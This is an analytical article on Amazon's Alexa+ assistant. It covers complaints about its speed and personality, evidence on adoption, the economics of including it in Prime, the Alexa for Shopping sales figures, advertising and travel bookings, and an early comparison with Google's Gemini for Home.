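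Alexa+ has been slow from the start. Rausch told Roose about an early internal demonstration in which it took more than 30 seconds to play a song. In November, Del Rey (2024) reported on an internal memo in which employees called the delay a critical shortcoming. The released version was much faster but still slow for simple commands such as turning on a light. PiunikaWeb (2025) described complaints of four to five second delays for commands that the original Alexa had carried out instantly. Moauro (2026), in *Alexa+ alla prova*, still considered speed the weak point in June, when Early Access had reached Italy.

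Amazon's answer to the delay is partly to sell new hardware. It told customers that the latest Echo devices are optimized for Alexa+, and readers of Notebookcheck confirmed that these respond faster, while Rotter noticed the delay on older devices. Buying a new speaker just to regain the speed people had before is a poor deal, especially since Amazon presents Alexa+ as an upgrade for speakers they already own. Siegler also doubted that hardware was the main problem. The language models run in Amazon's data centers, so a new speaker can remove only part of the delay.

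Some people dislike the new personality even when Alexa+ does what they ask. Rath's partner jokingly asked for "mediocre recipes", and Alexa+ answered with jokes of its own. They laughed at the time, but she later found the exchange increasingly unsettling. Some customers disliked what they heard as a "Valley Girl" way of speaking, and a Reddit user quoted by TechRadar didn't want "an assistant with attitude". When Del Rey said he was surprised to be told to unplug his Echo, Alexa+ answered, in effect, that this was his problem. Panos Panay told him that Amazon was "testing a few of the boundaries" of how much personality people want.

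Amazon has done the most about this third complaint, which is also the easiest to deal with. TechCrunch reported at the release that Amazon had made changes after testers complained that Alexa+ talked too much, interrupted at the wrong times or had an unpleasant voice. Customers can now choose the Brief speaking style and any of eight voices, though there is no similar setting to prevent forgotten alarms. One of the voices is a more natural version of the original, which Wroclawski chose after his wife objected to a livelier one.

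### How many homes have these problems?

Amazon's Rausch told TechCrunch in February 2026 that a low single-digit percentage of people had gone back to the original Alexa. This figure is better evidence than forum threads because it covers everyone with access. But until shortly before the release, most of those people had asked for Alexa+ or bought a new Echo, so they were probably more patient than customers whom Amazon upgraded automatically. The figure also misses unhappy customers who don't know the command to switch back or who just use the speaker less.

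A low percentage can also mean a lot of people. If 30 million customers had Alexa+ and 3% of them went back to the old Alexa, that would be 900,000 people, more than enough to produce many complaints on Reddit.

Amazon also told GeekWire that people converse with Alexa+ two to three times as much as they did with the original Alexa, and that use keeps growing. Wroclawski's household fits that description. But more conversation isn't always a good sign. Alexa+ once kept asking the reviewer pogueman to choose between Grubhub and Uber Eats for a food order, even after several answers of "Grubhub." Depending on how Amazon measures use, that exchange could count as high engagement.

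Forum posts are even weaker evidence. People whose lights work rarely post about it, so counting complaints can't give a failure rate. eMarketer's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* forecasts that 22.7% of the US population, or about 77 million people, will use Alexa in 2026. Five hundred complaints would come from fewer than one in 100,000 of them. Posts can still show that a particular fault exists, and the one about the fan is specific enough for Amazon's engineers to check.

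Professional reviews have a similar limit, but faults that recur across them are stronger evidence. Suppose ten reviewers test Alexa+ in ten separate homes and two have serious trouble playing music. The chance of at least two reviewers having this trouble would be about 0.4% if it affected one home in a hundred, and about 26% if it affected one in ten. Reviewers connect more accounts and devices than most families do, so they probably run into more faults. Still, music trouble in about a tenth of homes would be consistent with both the bad reviews and Amazon's statement that most customers have a better experience.

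Amazon could largely settle whether Alexa+ works better than the old Alexa by publishing how often each version gets a timer, alarm or song request right on the first try. It has instead answered critics by citing how many users opt out of Alexa+ and how much they use it.

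## Why did Amazon put the assistant inside Prime?

Amazon had a financial reason to replace an assistant that many Echo owners were content with. It had sold the speakers cheaply, hoping people would later spend money through them, but most didn't. It then considered a monthly fee for a better Alexa, but even a fairly successful fee would have covered only a fraction of its losses. Inside Prime, Alexa+ can earn money indirectly by attracting members, keeping them or getting them to buy more. Whether it earns enough depends on what it costs to run, which Amazon has not published.

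### Cheap speakers and free timers

Amazon originally planned to make its money on what Echo owners bought from it by talking to the device, Dana Mattioli reported in the Wall Street Journal in July 2024. Pixel Envy's *Amazon Has Lost Billions Selling Millions of Alexa Devices* quotes her comparison of the Echo to a Gillette razor, which the company sold for very little because it earned its money on the blades. Echo speakers and Fire TV Sticks tended to cost more to make and sell than their list prices, according to Newser's summary of the same report. Amazon wanted to "make money when people use our devices", according to an internal document that McGraw Hill's *Amazon's Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) quotes.

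But a razor's owner has to keep buying blades. An Echo owner can set timers and ask about the weather for ten years without spending anything, while Amazon pays for the servers. One former senior employee feared that Amazon had hired 10,000 people only to build "a smart timer", according to a Journal extract reproduced in Slashdot's *Alexa Is in Millions of Households* (2024). News that Amazon employees had listened to Echo recordings also damaged Alexa's image as a trusted shopping assistant, according to McGraw Hill.

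Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, according to internal documents that the Journal reviewed. Those losses weren't all from Alexa, because the business also includes Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells. They averaged about $5 billion a year, which fits an earlier Journal report, cited by Fortune (2022), of annual operating losses above $5 billion. The Journal couldn't determine the losses for years before 2017 or after 2021.

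Amazon put up with this partly because one of its internal measures made the devices look better. GeekWire describes the measure, "downstream impact", which gives a product a financial value based on what its buyers later spend with Amazon. It is hard to know what they would have spent anyway. If a household spends $1,000 a year with Amazon, buys an Echo, and then spends $1,100, the Echo may have caused the extra $100, or the household may have spent more for another reason, such as having a baby. If the household also bought a Kindle that year, Amazon could credit both devices with the same $100.

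Amazon replied that it values what customers do with its services as well as what they pay for devices, and that its devices organization had built many profitable businesses. But the Journal described chief executive Andy Jassy as less tolerant of such losses.

### What Amazon got for the money

The losses did give Amazon a very large number of devices already in use, through which it could deliver a new assistant without selling anyone a speaker. It is less clear exactly how many there are. Amazon had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices as of 2023, according to SmartHouse's *Amazon Has Been Losing Billions For Nearly A Decade Flogging Hardware Devices*, and in June 2024 a spokesperson told Fortune that "over half a billion" were in homes around the world. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy reported 600 million "active endpoints across devices, cars, offices, Fire TV, and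 Prime Video".

The 600 million figure counts endpoints, the places where someone can use Alexa. A family with two Echo speakers, a Fire TV and the Prime Video app could count as four, so the figure is not the number of customers or Echo speakers.

Bank of America analysts led by Justin Post estimated that Alexa had 100 million users by assuming that one device in five is active and has its own user (Daniel, 2024, *Amazon's money-bleeding Alexa division could face more cuts*). The assumption is rough, but the estimate is a better starting point than the device count for working out what Amazon could charge.

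### The fee Amazon considered first

In 2024, Reuters reported that Amazon was considering charging $5 to $10 a month for the new Alexa. Post's team calculated that Amazon would receive $600 million a year if 10% of 100 million users paid $5 a month, and $1.2 billion if they paid $10. That is between an eighth and a quarter of the losses of around $5 billion a year, before Amazon pays for the computing the new assistant needs.

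Even 10% may have been optimistic. 9to5Mac argued at the time that someone who buys an Echo because it costs $29 is very unlikely to want to pay a monthly fee for it. Post himself listed free alternatives, including ChatGPT, Siri and the original Alexa, and suspected that AI would be more useful on a phone or computer than on a home speaker. His team warned that Amazon might cut its investment in Alexa further if customers didn't buy a paid version. According to the Journal, some people inside Amazon also doubted that the fee would work.

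A fee would also have left the original Alexa as Amazon's main voice assistant if nine households in ten had declined to pay. The company would have had to keep improving it while building its successor for a minority. Jassy describes in his letter how hard it was to rebuild Alexa while serving its existing customers, and that work would have been difficult to justify for a tenth of them.

### A price that leads to Prime

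Amazon set the price of Alexa+ at least twice as high as the one it had considered, but included the assistant in Prime, so almost nobody needs to pay that price. Alexa+ alone costs $239.88 a year. Prime still costs $139, the same as since February 2022, according to Money Talks News' *Prime Still Costs $139. But Here Are 6 Perks Amazon Took Away* (2026). Even a household that wants only Alexa+ would save about $100 a year by buying Prime.

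GeekWire's report of 4 February 2026 interprets the separate price as a way to "reinforce the market value" of what Prime members get, more than as a serious attempt to sell subscriptions. Amazon's Daniel Rausch made much the same pitch in *Alexa+, Amazon’s AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S* (Perez, 2026), describing members' unlimited access as basically a paid tier. The price in Japan supports this interpretation. *プライム会員には追加料金なしの生成AI｢Alexa+｣日本上陸､アマゾンはなぜChatGPTと同じ月額3000円のAIを家庭に持ち込むのか* (石井, 2026) points out that the 3,000 yen a month Amazon charges there matches the price of ChatGPT. Amazon seems to have chosen a figure people already associate with a good chatbot.

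But a benefit's list price is a poor guide to its value. In 2025, the JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth estimated that Prime's benefits were worth about $1,430 a year, roughly ten times the membership fee, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime members brace for sticker shock*. Totals like this depend heavily on the price assumed for each benefit. Alexa+ would add $239.88 at its list price, but it may be worth close to nothing to a member who only sets two timers a day and could do that with the original Alexa.

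Amazon has meanwhile removed other benefits. Prime Video has carried advertising since January 2024, and members now pay $4.99 a month to avoid it, Money Talks News reports. Since April 2026, they have also needed that add-on to watch in 4K. Prime has become worse at the same price for a member with a large television and no Echo, though a member with several Echo speakers may feel that Alexa+ makes up for the loss.

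### How a bundle can earn more than a fee

Bundling means selling several things together at one price. It can work even when few people would buy one of the items separately, because customers value the items differently. The example that follows uses invented figures for the most that each of two households would pay per year.

| | Prime without Alexa+ | Alexa+ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
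| First household | $150 | $10 | $160 |
| Second household | $130 | $30 | $160 |

If Amazon sells Prime for $139 and Alexa+ separately for $30, the first household buys only Prime, the second buys only Alexa+, and Amazon takes in $169. If Amazon includes Alexa+ in Prime at $139, both households join and it takes in $278. The second household, which valued Prime alone at $9 less than its price, joins because of the assistant.

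A benefit can also pay for itself by stopping members from cancelling or by getting them to buy more. Amazon has reason to care about the extra purchases. Prime members shop more often and are worth more to the company over time, according to Forrester's *Six Ways That Prime Fuels Amazon’s Retail Growth*, written after an Amazon event for analysts. The article calls Echo speakers and other Alexa devices the gateway to shopping through Prime. Amazon itself says that members order "meaningfully more often" thanks to fast, free delivery. It is less obvious why a better conversation with a speaker would make them order more.

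In the textbook examples of successful bundles, such as television channels and office software, serving one more customer costs almost nothing, but every request to Alexa+ uses processors in a data center. The most expensive customers for Amazon are households that would have paid for Prime anyway and now talk to Alexa+ all day, because they add computing costs without bringing in extra revenue.

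### A break-even for one hundred households

To illustrate how much Alexa+ would have to bring in, suppose it costs Amazon $18 a year to serve one household. That is about five cents a day, or a quarter of a cent per request at twenty requests a day. Suppose also that Amazon keeps 5% of what customers spend in its store as profit. Serving one hundred households then costs $1,800 a year. The table shows what it would take to cover this through memberships alone or through shopping alone, and what happens if the cost is half or twice as high.

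| Assumed cost per household | Cost of 100 households | Extra Prime memberships needed at $139 | Or extra spending needed per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $900 | 7 | $180 |
| $18 | $1,800 | 13 | $360 |
| $36 | $3,600 | 26 | $720 |

A prevented cancellation is worth $139 to Amazon here, the same as a new membership. But it would be hard to cover the cost just by preventing cancellations. If ten of the hundred households would otherwise have left Prime during the year, and all ten stayed because of Alexa+, Amazon would keep $1,390 and still be $410 short.

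The membership column is also too favorable, because it leaves out what Amazon spends on a member's parcels and films. If Amazon kept only $40 of each $139 after those costs, it would need 45 extra memberships per hundred households instead of 13, which is more than any voice assistant is likely to bring in.

A mixture of extra memberships and extra spending is more plausible. Four extra memberships at the full $139 bring in $556. The remaining $1,244 requires about $249 of extra spending per household, or $21 a month. A family that buys groceries and household goods from Amazon would need only a few additional orders to reach that amount.

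The spending has to be additional. If a family asks Alexa+ to order the dog food it used to order on a phone, Amazon sells no more dog food and has also paid to run the assistant. This is the old problem with "downstream impact" in a new form, because Amazon can easily count purchases made through Alexa+, but those purchases might have happened without it. Amazon's claim that people who try Alexa+ sign up for Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate, reported by Customer Experience Dive (2026), raises the same doubt, since people curious enough to try it may have been more likely to join anyway.

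Amazon could test whether Alexa+ affects Prime renewals and spending. Because it upgraded households at different times, it could compare those that got Alexa+ early with similar ones that got it late. The comparison would be most convincing if Amazon had chosen the upgrade dates at random.

### Raising the price of Prime

Amazon could recover the $18 per household more simply by charging members more. In the example, both households would still buy the bundle at $160. Anmuth estimated in *JPM flags $3bn Amazon boost from Prime repricing, reiterates Best Idea status* (2025) that raising the US price by $20 would bring Amazon about $3 billion a year, and he expected few members to leave. That is two and a half to five times what Post's team thought a separate Alexa fee might earn, even though Post's figure covered users worldwide. The increase would earn more because nearly every member would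 pay it, while nearly everyone would refuse the larger Alexa fee.

MarketBeat, a website for investors, made this argument directly, describing Alexa+ as a justification for raising the annual fee to $159, a price then rumored. That increase has not happened so far. Money Talks News' *Is an Amazon Prime Price Hike Coming?* (2026) reported at the end of September that JPMorgan's analysts had moved their forecast for an increase to 2027. Amazon did announce an increase in Mexico that month, raising the monthly fee from 99 to 129 pesos but the annual fee only from 899 to 945.

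Amazon raised Prime's US price in 2014, 2018 and 2022, years before it released Alexa+, so Alexa+ would not account for all of a future increase. At most, it could make the increase larger or lead more members to accept it. If Prime goes up to $159 a year, it will still cost about $81 a year less than Alexa+ alone.

### Immediate reach

The best argument for bundling Alexa+ with Prime is speed. Amazon was years behind ChatGPT, and Prime gave it a way to catch up. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a research firm cited by GeekWire, estimates that more than 200 million people in the United States are Prime members. Those with a compatible speaker could use Alexa+ without buying a new device or subscription, and Amazon upgraded some of them automatically.

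According to Amazon, Prime access also covers the whole household, so a parent, a teenager and a grandparent can all use the kitchen speaker under one membership. This suits a shared device better than a subscription tied to one person would, and each user gives Amazon another chance to make the assistant part of the family's routine.

It is less certain whether that makes people stay in Prime. MarketBeat argues that a member who relies on Alexa+ to draft emails, summarize documents and organize schedules will find Prime painful to cancel. Drafting and summarizing are weak reasons to stay, because free chatbots do both, and the Alexa website handled documents poorly in GeekWire's test. A family calendar or a set of home routines would be harder to replace. But when a household leaves Prime, its speakers go back to the original Alexa, which can still turn on the lights, so losing Alexa+ matters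 only to people who use the features it added.

### Costs that grow with use

Most subscription businesses want members to use a service more, because frequent users tend to stay, but Amazon has to weigh this against the computing bill. Jassy wrote in April that customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before, and for longer. If computing costs rose in proportion, a household would move from the $18 row of the table to the $36 row, and Amazon would need twice as many extra memberships or twice as much extra shopping to break even.

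Bonggolto reports that documents on the unreleased Moonraker project show some Amazon leaders were alarmed by the rising cost of the models behind the assistant, and that Amazon was testing Moonraker with more advanced models from Anthropic. The errands that might persuade someone to keep Prime are also the requests that cost the most to process. The Next Web reported that Anthropic will switch to charging by the token in 2027. That gives Amazon another reason to move requests to its own models.

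Answering Prime members' questions also takes up processors that Amazon could otherwise rent to cloud customers. In July 2026, Jassy told investors that the company would spend $220 billion that year, mainly on data centers and equipment for AI, and would still not have enough capacity to meet demand, according to *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* (Herrera, 2026). The cost of the free assistant therefore includes the cloud income Amazon gives up, as well as electricity and equipment.

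The bundle also hides how much people would pay for Alexa+. If Amazon had charged $5 a month, it would have known within a year how many households valued the new Alexa at $60 a year. It can't learn this from separate subscriptions at $19.99, because anyone willing to pay that much can get Alexa+ for less through Prime. A low number of separate subscribers might mean that few people want Alexa+, or only that those who want it get it through Prime.

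Alexa+ reaches many people through older speakers, but some reviewers found it slow on them, and a member who has a bad first week on an old Echo is unlikely to renew Prime for Alexa+. Newer devices respond faster, and Amazon has been releasing more of them. In October 2026 it introduced five, including a 16-inch display and a bedside clock (Amazon, 2026). It also released more expensive tablets, according to *Amazon launches premium Alexa tablets to take on Apple and Samsung* (Herrera, 2026).

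But in August, Amazon raised the price of its basic Echo Dot from $49.99 to $79.99 and that of the Echo Show 11 from $219.99 to $249.99. It blamed the cost of memory chips, which are scarce because of demand from AI data centers, and said it would keep offering promotions. At the August price, without a promotion, a Prime member whose speaker is too slow to run the free assistant properly would pay more than half the price of a year's membership to replace it with an Echo Dot.

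## What does Amazon earn from Alexa+ beyond the subscription?

Alexa+ can earn Amazon money even if nobody pays for the assistant itself. Customers can use it to buy from Amazon's store, advertisers can pay to reach them while they do, and other companies can take bookings through it. Amazon doesn't report any of this income separately. Andy Jassy has given investors percentages, but most of them are about another product, Alexa for Shopping. They show that Alexa for Shopping users spend more per order than other customers, but not how much of the difference is due to the product.

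### Orders from Amazon's own store

When a customer asks an Echo for more dog food, Alexa+ can order it with the card and address that Amazon already has. Amazon keeps the difference between the price and its costs if it sells the dog food itself, and collects fees from the seller if another company does. The second case is more common, as other sellers accounted for 61% of the items that customers bought from Amazon worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon North American Sales Grow 16% in Second Quarter 2026* (2026).

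Dog food is easy to reorder by voice because the customer already knows the brand and the size. A vacuum cleaner is harder to buy that way because most people want to see pictures and compare several models before they spend $200, and a speaker without a screen can only read the options aloud. Alexa for Shopping avoids this problem because it works inside Amazon's website and phone app.

### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

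Amazon introduced its AI shopping assistant in early 2024 under the name Rufus. Customers opened it through a chat bubble and asked questions such as whether a jacket was machine washable, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026). Amazon later let customers have Rufus restock household goods, or have its Auto Buy feature purchase a product once the price fell to a level they had set.

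Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus in May 2026, according to Retail Dive (2026). Amazon describes the new assistant as a combination of Rufus and Alexa+, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* repeats that description. Only the Rufus name disappeared, and Alexa+ still exists separately as the assistant on Echo devices. Alexa for Shopping recommends and compares products, shows how an item's price has changed, and can send an alert when it drops. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had added more than 100 capabilities by the end of October, such as editing gift registries, explaining refunds and pausing recurring deliveries.

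Someone who asks about a jacket in Amazon's shopping app counts as a user of Alexa for Shopping, even if they have never spoken to an Echo, so the number of people who use it doesn't measure how many use Alexa+. Jassy made the two easy to confuse on the July earnings call. Right after listing countries that Alexa+ had reached, he said "hundreds of millions of customers are using new Alexa experiences", according to the transcript in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

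Amazon's figures for the shopping assistant go back to the Rufus period. The earliest in this table come from PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*.

| Announced | Name at the time | Customers | What Amazon told investors about sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Rufus | 250 million | Users are 60% more likely to complete a purchase; over $10 billion in extra sales a year |
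| February 2026 | Rufus | 300 million in 2025 | Nearly $12 billion in extra sales a year |
| July 2026 | Alexa for Shopping | Over 350 million in 12 months | US users spend over 40% more per order |
| October 2026 | Alexa for Shopping | Over 400 million in 12 months | US users spend 50% more per order |

The July figure covers twelve months, at least nine of them before the name change, so many of the 350 million customers must have used Rufus, and some may not have opened the assistant since. The total had already grown by 50 million in the last months of 2025, so it isn't clear evidence that the Alexa name brought in new people.

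Jassy also said in July that active users had nearly doubled and that interactions had risen more than fivefold. These were probably year-over-year increases, since the transcript shows that Amazon's head of investor relations opened the call by saying that all comparisons were with the same period of 2025 unless otherwise stated. PYMNTS wrote that active users nearly doubled "during the quarter", which would be extraordinarily fast. If users doubled in a year while interactions grew fivefold, the average active user had about two and a half times as many interactions as before.

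Constantin reported that by October, interactions were up 570% from a year earlier. Jassy did not define an interaction in his July remarks. If the term includes every tap on a suggested question, Amazon could raise the total by suggesting more questions.

### How a large gap can appear without any effect

"We find that everywhere Alexa goes, it drives momentum for the business," Jassy said in July, as quoted by Retail Dive. For example, he said that in the United States, the average order of an Alexa for Shopping user is more than 40% larger than that of other customers. He also said that people who have tried Alexa+ join Prime at a rate nearly 25% higher.

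"Drives" is a claim about cause. Both examples, however, compare people who chose to use an assistant with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose that there are only two kinds of shopper, heavy ones who spend $70 an order and light ones who spend $30, and that the assistant changes nothing about what either kind buys. Heavy shoppers visit the store more, so they are more likely to come across the assistant and try it. If they make up 70% of its users but only 30% of non-users, the average orders are:

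Users: 0.7 × $70 + 0.3 × $30 = $58

Non-users: 0.3 × $70 + 0.7 × $30 = $42

In this example, users spend 38% more per order than non-users, close to the 40% that Jassy reported, even though the assistant has produced no extra sales. If heavy shoppers instead make up 75% of users and 25% of non-users, users average $60 per order and non-users $40. The gap is then 50%, which matches the October figure. The increase from 40% to 50% in three months could therefore come from a small change in who uses the assistant.

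These shoppers are invented, and the real assistant probably does lead to some extra sales, since a customer who learns that a jacket is machine washable may buy it instead of giving up. But the example also shows the problem with the older claim that people who use Rufus on a shopping trip are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Someone who asks how to wash a jacket is already considering buying it, while many of the people who don't ask are only browsing.

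Spending per order is also a poor measure of what Amazon gains, because Jassy's comparison leaves out how often each group orders. A customer who used to place two $40 orders and now places one $60 order spends 50% more per order but $20 less in total, though Amazon may save on delivery.

Jassy also gave no starting rate for the Prime figure. If 4% of people without Prime would normally join in a given period, a 25% higher rate would add one member for every hundred people, compared with five if 20% would normally join.

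A better reason to think that Alexa+ leads some people to join Prime is that when the free trial ended in February, some people who had tested it on an Echo must have joined to keep it. But they can't explain much of Prime's overall growth, which was in double digits over the year to the second quarter. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, discussed that growth on the July call alongside wider selection, competitive prices and fast delivery, according to Statementdog, and did not mention Alexa+ in that part of the call.

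### What a randomized trial would add

Amazon could measure the effect of Alexa for Shopping by choosing at random which customers see it. With millions of people in each group, both groups would have almost the same mix of heavy and light shoppers. Amazon would then need to compare everyone who was shown the assistant, including those who never used it, with everyone who wasn't.

In the example, suppose each group is half heavy shoppers and half light ones, so the average order in both is $50. Half of the first group uses the assistant. If it has no effect, its users still average $58 and the rest $42, but the whole group averages $50, the same as the group that never saw it, so comparing the two groups removes the 38% gap. If the assistant instead adds $2 to each user's order, the first group's average rises to $51. Because only half the group used the assistant, that $1 difference corresponds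 to an effect of $2 per user. Amazon should also run such a trial for several months and count total spending, because the assistant may lead people to buy sooner without buying more.

Jassy cited no such trial for the 40% figure, which he presented as a difference between customers who use the assistant and those who don't. Amazon comes closer to claiming causation when it credits Rufus with nearly $12 billion in "incremental" annualized sales, meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise. Modern Retail reports the figure without explaining how Amazon calculated it. Amazon may well have used an experiment, but outsiders can't judge the estimate without knowing the method.

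Amazon's two retail segments had combined sales of $156 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026). Taken at face value, $12 billion a year would be about 2% of their annual sales at that rate, or $40 for each of 300 million customers. If Amazon keeps 5% of sales as profit, as in the break-even example for Prime, it earns $2 a year per customer before paying to run the assistant. Rufus's contribution would be useful but small, which fits the idea that most of the 40% gap comes from who uses the assistant.

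These sales figures don't include orders people place by talking to an Echo. Sales per user may be higher or lower with Alexa+, because browsing is harder by voice but adding an item to an order while cooking is easier.

### Advertising in conversations and on screens

Amazon sees advertising as a second way to make money from conversations. At a 5% margin, it has to sell $20 of goods to earn a dollar. It keeps far more of each dollar from advertisers because it doesn't have to buy, store and deliver a product. In July 2025, Jassy told investors that longer conversations with Alexa+ would create opportunities for advertising, both to help people discover products and to bring in revenue.

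The most developed format so far is the sponsored prompt, which Amazon began introducing in November 2025. It looks like a suggested question and appears among search results or on a product page. A shopper looking for running shoes might see a question about a particular brand, and clicking it starts a conversation with the shopping assistant. According to Modern Retail, Jassy said in April that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a brand's prompt continue the conversation about that brand.

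In July, he said that people who click a sponsored prompt buy something 48% more often than those who don't, and spend 21% more on average. Advertisers should be as careful with these numbers as investors should be with the 40%. A person who clicks a question about a brand of running shoe is more likely to want running shoes. To judge whether the prompt works, an advertiser needs to know how many of those people would have bought the shoes without it.

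Advertising is harder on a speaker than on a search page. A search page can show dozens of products, and a shopper can scroll past the few sponsored ones. A voice assistant can list only two or three products before the listener loses track, so a paid suggestion takes up much more of the answer. Amazon also sells ads on the Echo Show's home screen, but people may find them intrusive on a display in the family kitchen. Ads were already among the complaints from Prime members whom Amazon upgraded to Alexa+ in January 2026.

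Jassy credits Alexa+ and Alexa for Shopping with helping Amazon's advertising business. Amazon lists the growing number of shoppers who discover products in the two assistants among the reasons for its advertising growth, but gives no revenue figure for either. It says its largest advertising business is Sponsored Products, the paid listings in its store.

Any effect of Alexa+ is hard to see in Amazon's total advertising revenue. That revenue grew 24% in the first quarter of 2026 and 26% in the second, then only 11% in the third, when it reached $19.64 billion. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026) links the drop to the move of Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, from July to June, which shifted some advertising into the second quarter. Combining the second and third quarters removes most of this distortion, because Prime Day falls within that period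 in both years. Revenue for the two quarters rose 18%, from about $33.4 billion in 2025 to $39.4 billion in 2026.

That is a healthy rate for a business of this size, but slower than the 24% of the first quarter. Amazon expects growth in the high teens for the last quarter of 2026, compared with 22% a year earlier. Unless something else slowed at the same time, ads in conversations are not yet bringing in much additional money. They are probably still small, and some advertisers may be paying for them with money they would otherwise have spent on ordinary listings.

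### Trips and voice payment

Bookings could bring Amazon money from purchases made outside its store. In October 2026, the travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced that customers would be able to plan and book trips through Alexa+, including flights, hotels, package holidays, trains and rental cars. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that the service would arrive over the following weeks. A customer describes the trip in ordinary words, and eDreams ODIGEO's own AI system finds personalized options and handles the booking.

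Amazon can therefore earn money from travel without building a travel agency. Online travel companies commonly earn commissions from hotels and other suppliers, and one of them could share its commission with the assistant that sent the customer. For example, if an agency earned $100 on a $1,000 trip and passed a fifth of that commission to Amazon, Amazon would receive $20, enough to cover the $18 a year that the earlier break-even example assumed for serving one household. Requests to set timers and control lamps bring in nothing, so Amazon has good reason to want such bookings, even if most families take only one or two trips a year.

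By the same calculation, a booking through Alexa+ may not be worth much to eDreams ODIGEO if the customer would have booked with it anyway, because the agency would be paying for a customer it already had. A partner will want to know whether Alexa+ brings it new customers, and Amazon's own sales figures leave the same question open.

Customers often abandon a purchase at the payment step, especially when buying by voice. Few people want to read a card number aloud, and a user who has to pay on a phone may decide to make the whole purchase there. Amazon Wallet, announced in July 2026 along with new developer tools, is meant to solve this. Mehrotra describes it as instant voice checkout for bookings, which lets the customer agree to a price and pay in the same conversation.

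Amazon could charge partners a fee for handling these payments, or offer Wallet cheaply to persuade more of them to connect. A low price would make sense at this stage, because people have little reason to try an assistant that can book few services. For example, a faster checkout would not have helped Del Rey, because Alexa+ couldn't book the sushi restaurant he wanted.

Paying by voice also makes mistakes more expensive. If Alexa+ books a flight for the wrong Friday, the airline may charge to change it, and one such mistake could stop a household from booking by voice for years.

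### Can customers trust a shopping assistant that Amazon owns?

When a customer asks Alexa+ for the best box grater, Amazon can earn money from the answer. It might make more on one grater than on another, or a manufacturer might pay to have its grater suggested. Amazon gains little if the best or cheapest grater is in a different store. The objection is that Alexa+ will therefore tend to give answers that suit Amazon, and that customers will rarely notice, because they asked it so they wouldn't have to compare the products themselves.

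The conflict is real, because advertisers can already buy sponsored prompts that influence which conversations customers have. Jassy told analysts in April that an assistant asks questions to narrow down what a customer wants, creating several chances to show relevant products, "many of which will be organic and some of which will be sponsored". Organic suggestions are those that nobody has paid for. How well customers are protected depends on whether they can tell the two kinds apart. A label next to a picture is easy to see, but a speaker has to say it aloud, which makes the answer longer.

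Some of the assistant's features clearly help customers at Amazon's expense. A price history can show that an item on "sale" cost the same last month, and price alerts and Auto-Buy let people wait for a lower price. Amazon presumably expects to earn more from customers who trust the store and come back than from charging each one as much as possible today. But Amazon's price history doesn't show whether another store sells the same item for less.

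Amazon's treatment of outside assistants is more troubling. In September 2026, it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). Muse is what Amazon CEO Andy Jassy calls a horizontal agent, a general assistant that can shop at many stores. Meta says shopping is already Muse's most common use.

Such an assistant could tell a customer that the grater is cheaper elsewhere, and it doesn't need to look at the sponsored listings that bring in most of Amazon's advertising revenue. According to Constantin, the Bank of America analyst Justin Post and others see Muse as a test for Amazon. Jassy said that outside agents did not cause the slower advertising growth in the third quarter.

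He answers the wider objection by saying that Amazon's assistant is better for its customers. In April he said that outside agents often get prices and product details wrong and don't know what a person has bought before. In October he said that few people shop through agents yet because the experience is "still not great", and that he expects Alexa for Shopping to become the main agent people use to shop at Amazon. He also expects Amazon to work with general-purpose agents eventually.

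Wrong prices give a customer good reason to avoid an outside assistant, but they give Amazon less reason to block outside assistants for everyone, especially if so few people use them. The missing shopping history is partly Amazon's doing, because Amazon holds the records and could let customers share them. Amazon also says it has taught Alexa+ to use other companies' websites as a person would, which is hard to reconcile with blocking Meta's assistant from Amazon's site.

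None of this proves that Alexa+ or Alexa for Shopping recommends worse products. When Alexa+ gave Roose the wrong answer about which box grater Wirecutter recommends, it was most likely an ordinary language model mistake. But a user couldn't tell such a mistake from a paid preference by hearing the answer. Someone outside Amazon could look for a pattern by asking for several hundred common products, recording which suggestions are sponsored, and comparing their prices and ratings with those of the alternatives. Until someone does, it makes sense to use the assistant to reorder dog food, but to check at least one other store before buying a vacuum cleaner.

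## How does Google's Gemini for Home compare?

Gemini for Home is Google's replacement for Google Assistant on smart speakers and displays. It is the closest rival to Alexa+, because Google also had to add a language model to speakers that people had bought years earlier for timers, music and lamps. In December 2026, Gemini is the cheaper choice for a household without Prime, while Alexa+ can handle more errands. Reviewers have mostly tested the two separately, so their reliability is harder to compare.

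### Google's position in February 2026

Google began putting Gemini on speakers in the United States on 28 October 2025, starting with subscribers to Google Home Premium, its paid smart-home plan, according to 9to5Google. Like Amazon, it called this phase early access. Google told customers at the time that Gemini could do everything Google Assistant could, though it might respond differently.

Early users found gaps in Gemini for Home. In *Google says its confusing Gemini Home rollout is going just great*, Tuohy cited Reddit users who said Gemini couldn't yet follow several commands in one sentence, which Google Assistant could do in a limited way. An Android Authority reviewer lost a feature that had worked since 2017, despite paying for one of Google's AI subscriptions. The reviewer still found Gemini much more capable overall, and thought that was worth waits of a couple of seconds.

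Some of the faults were basic. Google's release notes for 17 March (Google, 2026) list recent fixes to recurring alarms and the snooze command, so both must have been unreliable when Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in February. Gemini could also confuse a.m. and p.m. when setting an alarm, which Google reported fixing in May. In February, Android Authority's *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable* described a couple who no longer got angry when their Google speakers misunderstood them. They tried again, and if that failed they used their phones.

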